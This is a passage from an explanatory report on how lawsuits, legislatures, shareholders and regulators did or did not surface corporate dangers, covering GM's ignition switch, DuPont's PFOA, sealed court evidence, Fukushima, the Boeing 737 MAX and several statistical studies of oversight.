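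This gave GM's directors an incentive to stay uninformed, because the less the company's lawyers told them, the safer they were from a claim that they had ignored a warning.

The House Energy and Commerce Committee began investigating after the recall, and mainly added an account of the regulator's mistakes. Its *Committee Report Details NHTSA Failures in GM Ignition Switch Recall* (2014) summarizes them. GM had sent NHTSA the trooper's report in June 2007, and the agency had commissioned three crash investigations of its own. But it failed to follow up, and its staff did not understand how newer airbag systems worked. Republicans controlled the committee while a Democratic president ran the agency, so the majority had a reason to look hard for mistakes, but the trooper's report is still difficult to explain away.

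GM agreed in 2015 to forfeit $900 million to the government. The company acknowledged 15 deaths, while IndustryWeek's *GM Reaches Settlement After Criminal Ignition Probe* (2015) gives a broader count of 124.

### From a cattle farm to a health study

By the late 1990s Wilbur Tennant, a farmer near Parkersburg, West Virginia, had lost about 150 cattle and blamed a DuPont landfill next door. Robert Bilott, a Cincinnati lawyer who usually defended chemical companies, sued DuPont for the family in 1999. Neither Tennant nor Bilott had heard of PFOA, a chemical that DuPont had used since the early 1950s to make Teflon at a nearby plant.

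Bilott came across a mention of PFOA in 2000 and asked DuPont for everything it had on the chemical. DuPont refused, a judge ordered it to comply, and Bilott received more than 110,000 pages. The documents showed that DuPont's researchers had found by 1961 that PFOA enlarged the livers of laboratory animals. In 1981, after its supplier, 3M, reported eye defects in newborn rats, DuPont checked seven babies born to exposed workers and found that two had defects of the eye or face. In 1984 DuPont found PFOA in tap water from nearby communities but did not warn the people drinking it.

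In March 2001 Bilott sent regulators, including the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), a letter with exhibits that ran to 972 pages. DuPont asked a federal judge to stop him from sharing the documents with the government, but the judge refused. The EPA already knew something about this family of chemicals, because 3M had agreed in 2000 to phase out a close relative of PFOA. Bilott's documents showed how much DuPont knew about PFOA and local drinking water. In 2004 the EPA accused the company of withholding information of this kind, and DuPont settled the next year for $16.5 million without admitting it had broken the law.

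Bilott had meanwhile filed a class action for people in six water districts. DuPont settled it in 2004 by agreeing to pay $70 million, filter the water and fund research by three epidemiologists acceptable to both sides. If they found a "probable link" between PFOA and a disease, meaning that a connection was more likely than not, DuPont would not dispute in later suits that PFOA could cause the disease. If they found no such link, residents could not sue over that disease.

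The class's lawyers spent much of the $70 million on a health survey that paid people $400 each to answer questions and give blood. About 69,000 people took part in 2005 and 2006. Their median PFOA level was roughly seven times that of the general US population. By October 2012 the panel had found probable links to six conditions: kidney cancer, testicular cancer, thyroid disease, ulcerative colitis, high cholesterol, and high blood pressure in pregnancy. It found no probable link to birth defects, the danger that had worried DuPont in 1981, which shows that a hazard described in an alarming internal memo still needs to be studied.

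DuPont's shareholders were late to raise concerns about PFOA. In 2006 and 2007 some of them, including a group allied with the United Steelworkers union, put proposals on the company's ballot asking for a report on phasing out the chemical. They also wanted DuPont to disclose more about what PFOA might cost investors. The proposals failed. In early 2006 the EPA had already asked DuPont and seven other companies to work toward eliminating PFOA by 2015, and DuPont did so.

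### Settlements that hide the danger

If the judge had granted DuPont's request, the EPA might have waited years for the documents. Companies usually hand over evidence under an order that keeps it confidential. *Testimony of Dan Levine and Lisa Girion, Reuters News* (2019) explains that without a trial, the public generally sees such evidence only if a lawyer files it with the court to support an argument. A judge may then seal the filing. In a suit that West Virginia brought against Purdue Pharma in 2001, evidence about how the company marketed the opioid OxyContin stayed sealed for nearly 12 years.

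Levine, Girion and two colleagues reviewed 115 of the largest groups of product liability cases from the previous 20 years. In about half, judges had let the parties seal evidence relevant to health and safety, and in 85 percent of those the judges gave no reason. *Sealing Order Reform* (Engstrom, Engstrom and Gelbach, 2026) analyzed more than 2 million federal civil cases and found that judges granted about 90 percent of requests to seal, although the law in most federal circuits requires a compelling reason. Some of those requests surely covered medical records or genuine trade secrets, so the rate does not measure how many dangers stay hidden. But about three-quarters of the requests were unopposed, which left judges to identify on their own any that would hide a danger.

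Victims have their own reasons to accept secrecy. Contesting it delays the case, and their lawyers are paid only if the case is won or settled, according to Claims Journal (2019). Goodwin (2021), a federal judge in West Virginia, has noted that the company may also be paying partly for secrecy. Even the Meltons, who reopened their case in 2014 because they believed GM had deceived them, settled the second time for a confidential sum (Crisco, 2015, *GM Settles Key Georgia Wrongful Death Ignition Switch Suit*).

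This secrecy can leave other people exposed to the same danger. Engstrom and colleagues describe Gus Barber, a nine-year-old who died on a hunting trip in Montana when a Remington rifle misfired. A rifle of the same model had shot a 14-year-old in both legs in a neighboring town 12 years earlier, but a federal court had sealed the record. According to Levine and Girion, judges began sealing evidence about the rifle's trigger in the early 1980s, and people had blamed the trigger for nearly 200 deaths by the time a judge refused to seal the evidence in 2014.

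### When the harm outgrows the company

Victims can sue only once they are hurt, and if the harm is a cancer that appears decades later, many will never connect it to a chemical plant. The PFOA study made that connection for residents of one valley, and about 3,500 of them then brought injury claims. DuPont had split off Chemours in 2015 with the Teflon business and much of the PFOA liability, and the two companies settled the cases in 2017 for $671 million, or about $190,000 per claim.

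Suits also work less well when the damage exceeds what the company could pay. In 2023 DuPont, Chemours and a third company that came out of DuPont agreed to pay US water systems $1.185 billion over PFOA and related chemicals, and 3M agreed to pay at least $10.3 billion. The EPA estimated in 2024 that meeting its new limits on such chemicals would cost about $1.5 billion a year. The two settlements would cover less than eight years of that cost.

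Bankruptcy can also free a business from liability for harm it caused. When GM went bankrupt in 2009, the new company that bought its business took on claims from people injured after the sale, but people injured earlier initially had to pursue what remained of the old company.

### Does fear of a lawsuit prevent harm?

Defenders of liability reply that its main benefit is invisible, because companies fix products to avoid being sued. In a 2022 study, Zenon Zabinski and Bernard Black tested this idea on hospitals in five states that had capped damages for pain and suffering in malpractice cases between 2003 and 2005. If the threat of suits makes hospitals careful, weakening it should make them less careful. Preventable harms to patients gradually became more common after the caps, compared with states that had not changed their rules.

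The evidence on liability in general is mixed. Paul Rubin and Joanna Shepherd found in 2007 that several limits on lawsuits were followed by fewer accidental deaths, perhaps because the limits made medical care and safety products cheaper. Lawsuits can deter hospitals relatively easily, since hospitals face malpractice claims constantly and patients often know who treated them.

The threat of lawsuits did not work on GM at first because its engineers did not think they had a safety problem. Changing the keys on 2 million cars would have cost less than $2 million, compared with the eventual $900 million forfeiture. When GM's lawyers later saw the risk of punitive damages, they settled individual cases before the company recalled the cars.

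### The dates

The Virginia expert's report was the first clear warning from a victim's suit in the GM case, ten months before Cooper exposed the change to the part. Bilott's letter was the first for PFOA, because the original suit blamed the landfill without naming the chemical.

| Danger | Insiders knew | Raised through a victim's suit | Harm | Corrected | Lead time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GM's ignition switch | By early 2002 | June 2012 | From July 2004 | New cars from 2006; recall from February 2014 | Minus 95 months |
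| PFOA in drinking water near Parkersburg | Toxic to animals by 1961; in tap water by 1984 | March 2001 | Built up over decades | Water filters after the 2004 settlement; DuPont ended use by 2015 | Negative, probably by decades |

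## What happened when both channels faced the same danger?

At Fukushima and at Boeing, legislators and shareholders could both have challenged a private company over a danger that people inside it knew about, but neither group got it fixed in time. A member of Japan's parliament asked about a loss of backup power more than four years before the Fukushima accident, and the government dismissed the question. Shareholders went to court only after people had been harmed.

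### A question about backup power

The publicly traded Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO) ran the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant. On March 11, 2011, an earthquake cut the plant's outside power supply. A tsunami then flooded the site of reactors 1 to 4, which was 10 meters above the local sea-level mark, and reached the electrical equipment on the lower floors of the buildings. Without power for cooling, three reactors melted down.

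Hidekatsu Yoshii, who had studied nuclear engineering, sat in the Diet, Japan's parliament, for the small Communist Party. In March 2006 he asked a committee what would happen if a tsunami drew the sea away from the pipes that supply reactors with cooling water. That December he submitted a written question asking what would happen to the fuel if an earthquake brought down the power lines and the backup generators and batteries failed too.

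According to Japan Press Weekly's *TEPCO vice-president assumed future loss of power* (2011), the government answered, "We don't need to consider that possibility." Japan Press Weekly is sympathetic to Yoshii's party, and the official text was blander. It promised that the government was taking every precaution to prevent such a situation.

Yoshii tried again on May 26, 2010, after a different party had taken power. Nobuaki Terasaka, who headed the Nuclear and Industrial Safety Agency, replied that a core could "logically" melt if a plant lost outside power and cooling for many hours. But he said operators had ensured safety by giving each plant several backup sources, according to Hiroshima Peace Media Center's *Gov't aware of possibility of reactor core's meltdown before quake* (2011).

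In his answer, Terasaka assumed that the backups would fail independently. If each of two generators has a one-in-a-hundred chance of failing when needed, the chance of losing both is one in 10,000, but only if nothing can disable them together. If a wave can flood the basement where both stand, the second generator adds almost no extra protection against it.

Yoshii described the accident correctly but didn't foresee its cause. He expected an earthquake and faulty equipment to cause the loss of power. His question was still specific enough to act on. An official who took it seriously could have asked each plant where it kept its generators and switchboards, and what might disable them all.

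### What the regulator and the company knew

After the 2004 Indian Ocean tsunami, the safety agency held a study session with several utilities, and a paper from August 2006 recorded that a 14-meter wave could flood Fukushima's turbine buildings and disable the power equipment (The Japan Times). Four months later, the government dismissed Yoshii's question, which the paper partly answered. The officials who drafted the reply either did not know about the paper or did not think it mattered.

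The agency belonged to the ministry that promoted nuclear power, and it had deferred to TEPCO before. In July 2002 a government earthquake research body concluded that a large tsunami-producing earthquake could strike anywhere along a stretch of sea floor that included the area off Fukushima. It put the chance for any one part of that stretch at about 6 percent in 30 years. The next month the agency asked TEPCO to calculate the tsunami such an earthquake would cause. A TEPCO engineer resisted for about 40 minutes, according to a judgment published by Courts of Japan, and the agency let the company treat the forecast as a subject for long-term research.

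TEPCO ran the calculation in 2008, when it had to recheck its plants against new earthquake rules, and got a wave of up to 15.7 meters. On June 10, engineers showed the figure to Sakae Muto, a senior nuclear executive, and told him that keeping the water out would take a wall about 10 meters high on ground 10 meters above sea level. The figure startled everyone in the room. Muto asked for more work, and in July he decided to have a civil engineering society study the forecast before TEPCO built anything.

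TEPCO's engineers had wanted to use the forecast mainly because one of its supporters was due to review the company's safety report for the agency. None of them expected such a large tsunami soon. The prospect of a strict reviewer had therefore brought TEPCO closer to building a seawall than any shareholder or member of the Diet had. But the agency did not receive the estimate of a 15.7-meter tsunami until March 7, 2011, four days before the disaster.

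In May 2012 TEPCO's chairman, Tsunehisa Katsumata, told investigators appointed by the Diet that nobody had given him the information from the 2006 study session. He said management might have acted if it had received the warning. But the court judgment shows that Katsumata attended a meeting in February 2009 where Masao Yoshida, who later ran the plant during the accident, said some people thought a tsunami of about 14 meters was possible. Nobody at the meeting asked who thought so or why.

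Katsumata may have been telling the truth about the 2006 paper. His testimony still makes the company's leaders sound less informed than they were.

### Shareholders who wanted to close the reactors

Some of TEPCO's shareholders had opposed nuclear power for two decades. They organized after a pump broke up inside a reactor at a neighboring TEPCO plant in 1989. At annual meetings from the early 1990s, they regularly proposed measures such as closing old reactors or leaving the nuclear business. Asia Business Daily also describes the people who later sued the directors as advocates of a nuclear phase-out.

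These proposals had more legal force than most American ones. In Japan, shareholders can propose a change to the company's articles of incorporation, which binds the company if two-thirds of the votes support it. None of the proposals came close to two-thirds. Even in June 2011, three months after the meltdowns, a motion to give up nuclear power won only about 8 percent of the votes.

A demand to close every reactor is too broad to count as raising the flood risk at one plant. It was also easy for other investors to reject, because banks and insurance companies held much of TEPCO's stock and closing the reactors would have cost them money every year. They might have been more open to a narrower request, such as a report on where each plant kept its generators, but an investor would first have needed a reason to ask about the generators.

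The one published clue was an essay that Masatoshi Toyota, a former TEPCO vice president who had helped plan the plant, wrote in 2002 for its 30th anniversary. After the accident, Yoshii told a Diet committee that Toyota had called the plant's internal power supply a "blind point" in the essay. Toyota also wrote that he had very little confidence in the emergency generators.

### The Diet investigates

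In late 2011 the Diet created its own commission on the accident, the first such commission in Japan's postwar history. Kiyoshi Kurokawa, a doctor and former president of the country's science council, led it. The commission could ask the Diet to compel documents. It held its hearings in public, interviewed more than a thousand people and reported in July 2012, about seven months after it started.

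The commission concluded that the accident was man-made and that TEPCO and the regulators could have foreseen and prevented it. The regulatory agency had known since 2006 that a tsunami higher than the plant's ground level could cut all its power, but had not ordered TEPCO to address the risk. The commission thought the regulators had come to serve the industry they were supposed to control.

The report was weak at assigning blame. In the preface to the English edition, Kurokawa attributed the disaster to ingrained habits of Japanese culture, such as a reluctance to question authority, and suggested that other people in the same jobs might have done no better. That may be fair to the individuals, but it takes Bovens's problem of many hands to an extreme, because blaming a whole country holds no one in particular to account.

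Shortly before the commission reported, the Diet passed a law creating a new regulator separate from the industry ministry. The regulator opened in September 2012, and from July 2013 its rules required plants to prepare for larger tsunamis and for a total loss of power. Utilities can still mislead the regulator. In 2026 the president and chairperson of Chubu Electric Power, the country's third-largest utility, resigned because the company had manipulated earthquake data for two reactors over several years (Japan Today's *Chubu Electric Power execs resign over falsified quake safety data for*).

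### Thirteen trillion yen

The shareholders' case took much longer. In November 2011 they asked TEPCO's internal auditors to sue the directors on the company's behalf. The auditors did not, so the shareholders filed a derivative suit in March 2012, as CNIC's *Former TEPCO Management Not Responsible for Fukushima Nuclear Disaster?* recounts. The plaintiffs, 42 by Nuclear Engineering International's count, sued five former executives, including Katsumata and Muto.

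In July 2022 the Tokyo District Court ordered four of the five to pay TEPCO 13.321 trillion yen, or about $92 billion at the exchange rate three years later. Taipei Times (2025) reports that this was thought to be the largest award ever in a Japanese civil suit. It covered three kinds of cost:

| Cost to TEPCO | Trillion yen |
|---|---|
| Dismantling the reactors and treating contaminated water | 1.6150 |
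| Compensating victims | 7.0834 |
| Cleaning up and storing contaminated soil | 4.6226 |

The district court found that the four "fundamentally lacked an awareness of the need for safety", according to a translation excerpted by the University of Chicago. It found that the fifth, Akio Komori, had also failed in his duty, but it was not convinced that orders he could have given from mid-2010 would have prevented the accident.

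On June 6, 2025, the Tokyo High Court overturned the award. JURIST's *Japan high court overturns Fukushima disaster compensation ruling* (2025) says the court found that a tsunami as large as the real one was not foreseeable. The judgment required foreseeability of a lower wave than this summary suggests, but it also required much stronger evidence.

The judges agreed with the shareholders that the directors could be liable without having foreseen the actual tsunami. Foreseeing any wave higher than the 10-meter ground would have been enough, because even one slightly higher could have cut the power. But the judges reasoned that directors who expected such a wave could not responsibly keep the reactors running during the years it would take to build defenses. They would have had to shut the plant, along with its neighbor Fukushima Daini. The directors were therefore liable only if the evidence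 in 2008 was strong enough to justify a shutdown to local governments, ministries and TEPCO's customers.

The 2002 forecast did not meet that standard. The body that issued it had rated its confidence in the location and probability as "C", or somewhat low. Six earthquake specialists surveyed in 2004 gave the forecast an average weight of 60 percent. A national disaster council had left it out of its plans. Other utilities and several academics had accepted TEPCO's decision to study the matter further, and nobody had told the company to stop running the reactors in the meantime.

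The shutdown test largely decided the case. The two plants generated about 66 billion kilowatt-hours a year, and fuel for replacement power would have cost at least 6.3 yen more per kilowatt-hour, or roughly 420 billion yen a year. If a disaster costs 13.3 trillion yen, spending that much to avoid one is worthwhile only if the chance of disaster exceeds about 3 percent a year. In 2004, TEPCO's consultants estimated that a 10-meter wave would reach reactor 4 slightly less than once in 100,000 years. They raised this to slightly less than once in 10,000 years in a report delivered just after the accident.

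Cheaper precautions look different. At one chance in 10,000, the expected loss is about 1.3 billion yen a year. That would pay for little more than a day of shutdown, but over 20 years it comes to about 27 billion yen, which could buy watertight doors and a generator on higher ground. (The calculation leaves out deaths and any suffering that compensation did not cover, so it probably understates what precautions were worth.)

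The shareholders had argued for such measures and said TEPCO could have made the buildings watertight in about two years. The judges replied that before 2011 the industry aimed to keep water off the site altogether, and that nobody would have relied on doors alone against a flood several meters deep. Their warning against hindsight is reasonable, but they compared the directors with an industry that had also failed to plan for flooding on the site.

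Japan Atomic Power, which runs the Tokai No. 2 plant down the coast, did more than TEPCO in response to the same forecast. When TEPCO told other utilities that it would wait, somebody at Japan Atomic Power asked whether it was all right to put the problem off like this. The company went along with TEPCO's plan for the official safety review, but by September 2009 it had built an embankment from leftover soil and fitted flood doors and barriers. The High Court considered the doors inadequate and did not take the work as evidence that the company expected a disaster. Even so, the work shows that a utility could take partial precautions without closing its plant.

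Hiroyuki Kawai, a lawyer for the shareholders, objected that under the ruling nobody could be liable for neglecting safety, because tsunamis and earthquakes are still impossible to predict (MarketBeat). The judges partly anticipated this objection, writing that courts should hold nuclear executives to a stricter standard now that everyone knows what happened at Fukushima. That may make directors more careful, but it does nothing about the next hazard that an industry collectively dismisses.

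The plaintiffs said they would appeal to the Supreme Court, according to TerraDaily, and the court does not appear to have ruled yet. In other cases, it held in June 2022 that the state was not liable to the victims, and in March 2025 it upheld the acquittals of Muto and another executive on criminal charges. Japan's law on nuclear damage requires TEPCO itself to pay regardless of fault.

Even if the award had stood, the four retired executives could have paid only a tiny part of it, since it was about four times TEPCO's market value just before the accident. Katsumata died in October 2024, and his heir accepted the estate on terms that limit liability to its assets. Any money recovered would have gone to TEPCO, which the government has controlled since 2012.

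### Audits that never mentioned the 737 MAX

The Fukushima dispute was about how likely the danger was. Boeing's engineers had a more ordinary problem, software that relied on a single sensor.

The 737 MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, which changed how it handled. To compensate, Boeing added software that could push the plane's nose down when a sensor indicated the nose was too high. On October 29, 2018, a faulty reading made the software repeatedly push down the nose of a Lion Air jet until it hit the sea off Indonesia, killing 189 people. On March 10, 2019, the same failure brought down an Ethiopian Airlines jet, killing 157 people.

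The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has too few engineers to check every part of an airliner, so it authorizes some of the manufacturer's own employees to approve work on its behalf. When Boeing was developing the MAX, a few dozen FAA staff oversaw about 1,500 Boeing employees in this program. The arrangement makes some sense because Boeing's engineers know the aircraft best, but they also depend on Boeing for their salaries and promotions.

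The Transportation Department's inspector general criticized the FAA's supervision of the program in 2011 and again in October 2015, 17 months before the agency certified the MAX. The second audit found that the FAA could not determine how many staff it needed for this work or direct them to the riskiest parts. The FAA agreed to make changes. In March 2019 the inspector general told senators that the agency expected to introduce a new oversight process by July, four months after the second crash.

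These audits do not count as warnings about the MAX because neither mentioned the plane or its software, but they did identify the right weakness. Congress nevertheless passed a law encouraging the FAA to delegate more work to manufacturers. It was signed on October 5, 2018, and the Lion Air jet crashed 24 days later.

### What the House committee found

The House Transportation Committee investigated for 18 months and published its report in September 2020. The committee's Democratic majority wrote the report, and the Republican members did not endorse it. Much of the evidence came from Boeing's files.

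In November 2012, a Boeing test pilot in a simulator took more than ten seconds to respond when the software activated by mistake, and considered the result catastrophic. Boeing's safety analysis assumed that pilots would react within about four seconds. In December 2015, an employee asked in an email whether the plane was vulnerable to the failure of one sensor. Some of the Boeing employees whose job was to represent the FAA knew about the simulator test, but the committee found no evidence that they had told the agency.

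The committee also released an analysis that the FAA completed in December 2018, between the two crashes. In it, the FAA estimated that without a fix the MAX fleet could have about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime. The agency had told pilots how to respond to a malfunction, and it let the planes keep flying while Boeing worked on the software.

The FAA grounded the MAX on March 13, 2019, after most other countries had done so, and allowed it back into service in November 2020. The revised software compares two sensors and can no longer push the nose down repeatedly. Regulators had secured that repair before Congress changed the law in December 2020. The new law required manufacturers to disclose more about safety-critical systems, gave the FAA more control over manufacturers' employees who act on its behalf, and ordered an expert review of Boeing's safety culture.

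### What Boeing's directors discussed

Boeing's investors seem not to have noticed the danger before the second crash. Seven weeks after the Lion Air accident, the board raised the dividend by 20 percent and approved buying back up to $20 billion of stock. The share price reached a record on March 1, 2019, nine days before the Ethiopian crash. Investors first sued over their losses that April.

Pension funds for public employees in New York and Colorado later led a derivative suit. They obtained a huge number of internal documents under Delaware's records law, which then let shareholders see more than it does now. In September 2021 Morgan Zurn, a judge on the Court of Chancery, applied the same legal test as in the Blue Bell case and allowed the claim against the directors to go ahead.

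According to Potter Anderson's *In Re The Boeing Company Derivative Litigation*, the shareholders alleged that no board committee was responsible for airplane safety. The audit committee dealt mainly with financial risk. Attendance at the board's first call after the Lion Air crash was optional, and when the directors discussed the accident a month later, they focused on keeping production going. They did not consider whether the MAX was safe until April 2019, after the FAA had grounded it. Managers occasionally reported to them, but the court described these reports as "one-sided at best and false at worst".

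The House report shows in detail how engineers and regulators handled the software, but it largely leaves out the board's role. The shareholders alleged that the directors, who had the power to dismiss the chief executive, had no regular way of hearing about the software. No trial tested these allegations.

### An insurance payment to Boeing

Two months after the ruling, the parties settled for $237.5 million. According to The D&O Diary, a blog about directors' insurance, the directors' insurers would pay all of it to Boeing, minus the lawyers' fees and expenses. The lawyers could ask for up to 12.5 percent, leaving Boeing about $208 million. The court approved the settlement in February 2022, and the directors did not have to pay anything themselves. The families of the dead received nothing from the settlement, as is normal in a derivative suit.

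The settlement returned about 1 percent of the more than $20 billion Boeing had lost because of the crashes and the grounding. Companies normally buy this insurance themselves, so shareholders had probably paid the premiums too. In January 2021 a separate agreement with federal prosecutors had required Boeing to provide $500 million for the victims' families, or about $1.4 million for each person killed.

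As in the Massey case, the insurers might have refused to pay if the shareholders had proved bad faith, so both sides had reason to avoid a trial.

Boeing also agreed to appoint another director with experience in aviation, engineering or product safety, and to create an ombudsman to hear employees' concerns. The board had already set up a safety committee in 2019. These changes at least address the faults the suit identified.

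### The door plug

On January 5, 2024, a panel blew out of the side of an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX 9 a few minutes after takeoff from Portland, Oregon. The panel, called a door plug, filled a space where some airlines have an emergency exit. Nobody was sitting in the seat next to the hole, and the crew landed with all 177 people alive.

The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates accidents, found that four bolts were missing. Workers at Boeing's factory in Renton, Washington, had opened the plug in September 2023 to repair rivets and had not put the bolts back. Nobody recorded that the plug had been opened, so nobody inspected it afterward. The board blamed Boeing for failing to train and supervise its factory workers, and also faulted the FAA's oversight.

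By then Congress had reformed certification, and Boeing's board had a safety committee and a new member. Both remedies were aimed mainly at preventing a repeat of the previous accident. Closer review of a new design will not prevent somebody from leaving out a bolt years later, and a board can read safety reports every month without learning of work that the company never recorded.

Congress was warned about Boeing's Renton factory 49 months before the door plug blowout. In December 2019, Edward Pierson, a former senior manager there, told the House committee that exhausted employees had been doing jobs out of order and that he had urged Boeing in June 2018 to stop production. He did not mention door plugs, but an inspector would have known from his testimony which factory to visit and what kind of mistake to look for.

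In February 2024, the expert review that Congress had ordered reported that Boeing's managers and employees had different views of how well the company handled safety, and that some employees doubted they could report problems without retaliation. The ombudsman was meant to help with the fear of retaliation. In October 2024, the inspector general reported that the FAA still had no effective system for finding and resolving Boeing's production problems.

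One blowout does not prove that the reforms were useless, but the regulator's response cost Boeing the most. The FAA capped MAX production at 38 jets a month and did not raise the cap until October 2025. To earn more, Boeing had to persuade the FAA that its factory was under control.

### The dates

In the table, Yoshii's question counts as raising the loss of backup power, but not the tsunami that caused it. For the MAX, the first date is the date of the simulator test.

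| Danger | Channel | Insiders knew | First raised | Harm | Corrected | Lead time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loss of all power at Japanese reactors | Diet | By 2002 | December 2006 | March 11, 2011 | New rules from July 2013 | 51 months |
| Tsunami above ground level at Fukushima Daiichi | Shareholders | By August 2006 | November 2011 | March 11, 2011 | Not before the accident | Minus 8 months |
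| Flight software on the 737 MAX | Congress | November 2012 | March 2019 | From October 29, 2018 | November 2020 | Minus 5 months |
| Flight software on the 737 MAX | Shareholders | November 2012 | April 2019 | From October 29, 2018 | November 2020 | Minus 5 months |

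## What do comparisons across many plants, firms and agencies show?

Government-owned facilities break US pollution rules slightly more often than similar private ones, and regulators fine them less often. Congressional hearings make agencies' mistakes somewhat less likely to recur, and mines became safer after Congress made their owners report violations to investors. These findings come from studies of many facilities, companies or agencies, most of which never had a famous accident, so they avoid the bias of judging oversight only by cases that ended in disaster.

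Researchers can only compare events that happen often enough to count, so these studies measure routine problems, such as missed water tests, injured miners and overpaid contractors. None of them measures the risk of a rare catastrophe or how quickly anyone detected a danger.

### Public and private owners under the same rules

The Clean Air Act and the Safe Drinking Water Act apply to governments as well as companies. In *When Governments Regulate Governments*, Konisky and Teodoro used these laws to compare public and private owners who do similar work under the same regulator. They covered 3,102 power plants and 1,009 hospitals from 2000 to 2011, and 4,277 water utilities from 2010 to 2013. They adjusted for each facility's size, state and past violations, and for the income and ethnic makeup of its county.

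| What they measured | How public facilities differed | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|
| Breaking any air pollution rule | 9% more likely (about 1 percentage point) | Yes |
| Serious, "high-priority" air violations | 20% more likely (about 1 percentage point) | Yes |
| Unsafe or improperly treated drinking water | 14% more violations (0.02 a year) | Yes |
| Failing to test water or report the results | 29% more violations (0.18 a year) | Yes |
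| Receiving any sanction for an air violation | About 1% less likely | No |
| Receiving a fine for an air violation | About 20% less likely | Yes |
| Facing formal action for a water violation | About 3% less likely | No |

The percentages make the gaps look larger than they are. About 11 percent of the power plants and hospitals broke an air rule in a given year, so being 9 percent more likely to break one added only about 1 percentage point. The gap in water testing is probably the most informative, because failing to take samples is a failure of management, while contaminated water may be the result of a dirty river.

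Konisky and Teodoro think public managers find it harder than private ones to pay for compliance. A private utility can usually pass the cost of a new filter on to its customers, while a city utility's manager has to persuade politicians to raise rates. Safety staff at the Mound weapons plant had the same difficulty when they asked year after year for a tornado repair.

Regulators also have less power to threaten public bodies. The EPA can threaten to put a company out of business but, as Konisky and Teodoro point out, it can't realistically do that to the US Navy. When a regulator fines a city's water department, the residents who drink the water pay the fine. Public bodies may also have allies in the legislature who can help them escape regulation. The Tennessee Valley Authority, a federal power company, lost a series of legal and administrative disputes over the environmental damage its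 Tellico Dam would do, but Congress then granted it an exemption.

The comparison has several weaknesses. Hospitals don't get their owners at random, and public ones often take the patients that private ones turn away. When Konisky and Teodoro extended the air comparison to many other kinds of facility, the gap in violations was no longer statistically significant. Scott Wallsten and Katrina Kosec had concluded in an earlier study of water systems that public and private owners differed little, although Konisky and Teodoro argue that the study's own figures show several differences. Recorded violations also depend on what regulators choose to record, so if regulators are more lenient with public utilities, the true gap is larger than the measured one.

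The study is also an imperfect comparison of oversight by legislatures and by shareholders. Local governments owned 302 of the 346 public power plants and the federal government only 15, so the results reflect city councils more than Congress. Most private hospitals in the United States are nonprofits, which have no shareholders. According to Indiana University's *Government agencies less likely than private to comply with environmental regulations*, Konisky has warned against treating the findings as a simple case for privatization, which can also reduce accountability.

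### Reactors that changed hands

A study of ownership is more convincing if it follows the same plants before and after a sale. In the late 1990s and early 2000s, price-regulated utilities sold about half of US nuclear reactors to independent companies that charged market prices. *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety* (Hausman 2014) compares the change in safety at these reactors with the change at the reactors that utilities kept. This method, called difference-in-differences, removes any trend that affected the whole industry equally.

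The reactors that the new owners bought had fewer malfunctions that forced an unplanned change in power, fewer fires and fewer serious enforcement actions, and their workers received less radiation. Some officials had feared that the new owners would neglect safety. The estimates are imprecise because such events are rare, but the reactors were also producing more electricity, which could have been expected to cause more incidents.

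Hausman (2014) suggests that the profit motive explains the improvement. A reactor that sells 1,000 megawatts at $40 a megawatt-hour loses $960,000 of revenue each day it is idle, so its owner has a strong reason to avoid incidents that lead to long shutdowns. Regulated utilities could generally recover their costs from customers, so they had less to lose. But this incentive depends on a regulator that will close an unsafe plant. It may also disappear when a plant is about to retire, because the owner has little future profit to protect.

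Lei and Tsai (2019), in *Market deregulation and nuclear safety*, reexamined the data on emergency shutdowns. After correcting what they saw as problems with the data and method, they found a much smaller effect, which was not statistically significant without 2008 and 2009. Hausman (2019) responded to their criticisms in *Comment*. An early draft, Hausman (2011), had concluded only that safety did not deteriorate and in some cases improved, a conclusion that fits the evidence better.

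The sales also left the reactors in private hands. The sellers were investor-owned utilities, according to *Electricity market deregulation and environmental regulation* (2019), so the reactors had shareholders both before and after. The sales changed how the owners earned their money.

No study of this size could show whether a meltdown became less likely. Suppose each unsold reactor had a one-in-1,000 chance of a meltdown every year, and a sale cut that in half. With 50 reactors in each group, the unsold group would have a 37 percent chance of going 20 years without a meltdown, and the sold group a 61 percent chance. If neither group had one, that would be very weak evidence about which was safer.

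Amore, Le Coq and Schwenen found in *Regulation, Compliance, and Proximity* that US nuclear plants farther from the regulator's regional office had more safety incidents and less emergency training for their staff. Remote plants may also have more trouble hiring good people, so distance from the inspectors may not fully explain these differences.

In *The effect of local monitoring on nuclear safety and compliance*, Bizet, Bonev and Leveque studied local commissions that monitor nuclear plants in France. Since 2006, these commissions of elected officials and knowledgeable residents have been able to investigate safety and inform the public, but they have no direct power over plant managers. Bizet and colleagues found that the monitoring made plants better at reporting their own faults but had little or no direct effect on safety. Better reports could still help a regulator that has the power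 to act on them.

### Two studies of hearings

Feinstein (2017), in *Congress in the Administrative State*, collected 14,431 "infractions" by federal agencies, meaning criticisms that appeared in inspector general reports, GAO lists of major challenges or newspaper editorials. Feinstein checked whether Congress held a hearing on each one within a year, and whether the problem reappeared in the data the next year. Infractions that got a hearing were 18.5 percent less likely to reappear than similar ones that did not.

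Agencies committed an average of 656 infractions a year, and 239 of those continued or recurred the next year. Feinstein estimates that hearings prevented another 47 from doing so, or about one in six of the infractions that would otherwise have continued or recurred.

In one of Feinstein's examples, Congress ordered NHTSA, the car safety regulator, to start collecting accident data from manufacturers in 2000, after faulty Firestone tires had killed more than a hundred people. The agency was slow to set up the system. Members of a House subcommittee criticized the agency's head at a hearing in February 2002, and the agency finished the first phase nine months later. It might have finished by then anyway, since the law had set a deadline of June 2002. In 2004 it issued the first recall based on the new data, but it later failed to identify GM's faulty ignition switch.

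A problem can disappear from Feinstein's data without anybody fixing it, because auditors move on to other subjects and editorial writers lose interest. Feinstein also found that committees are most likely to hold a hearing when the agency has reason to fear new legislation. Such an agency might have changed its behavior without a hearing, which would make hearings look more effective than they are.

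Ban and Hill measured the share of an agency's payments that were improper, which does not depend on whether anyone complained. They found that this share fell slightly after hearings, by about 0.1 percentage points a year for whole agencies and about 0.17 for individual programs. In 2021, a federal highway program made $697 million of improper payments out of $49 billion. A drop of 0.2 percentage points would have reduced the improper payments by $99 million, to $598 million.

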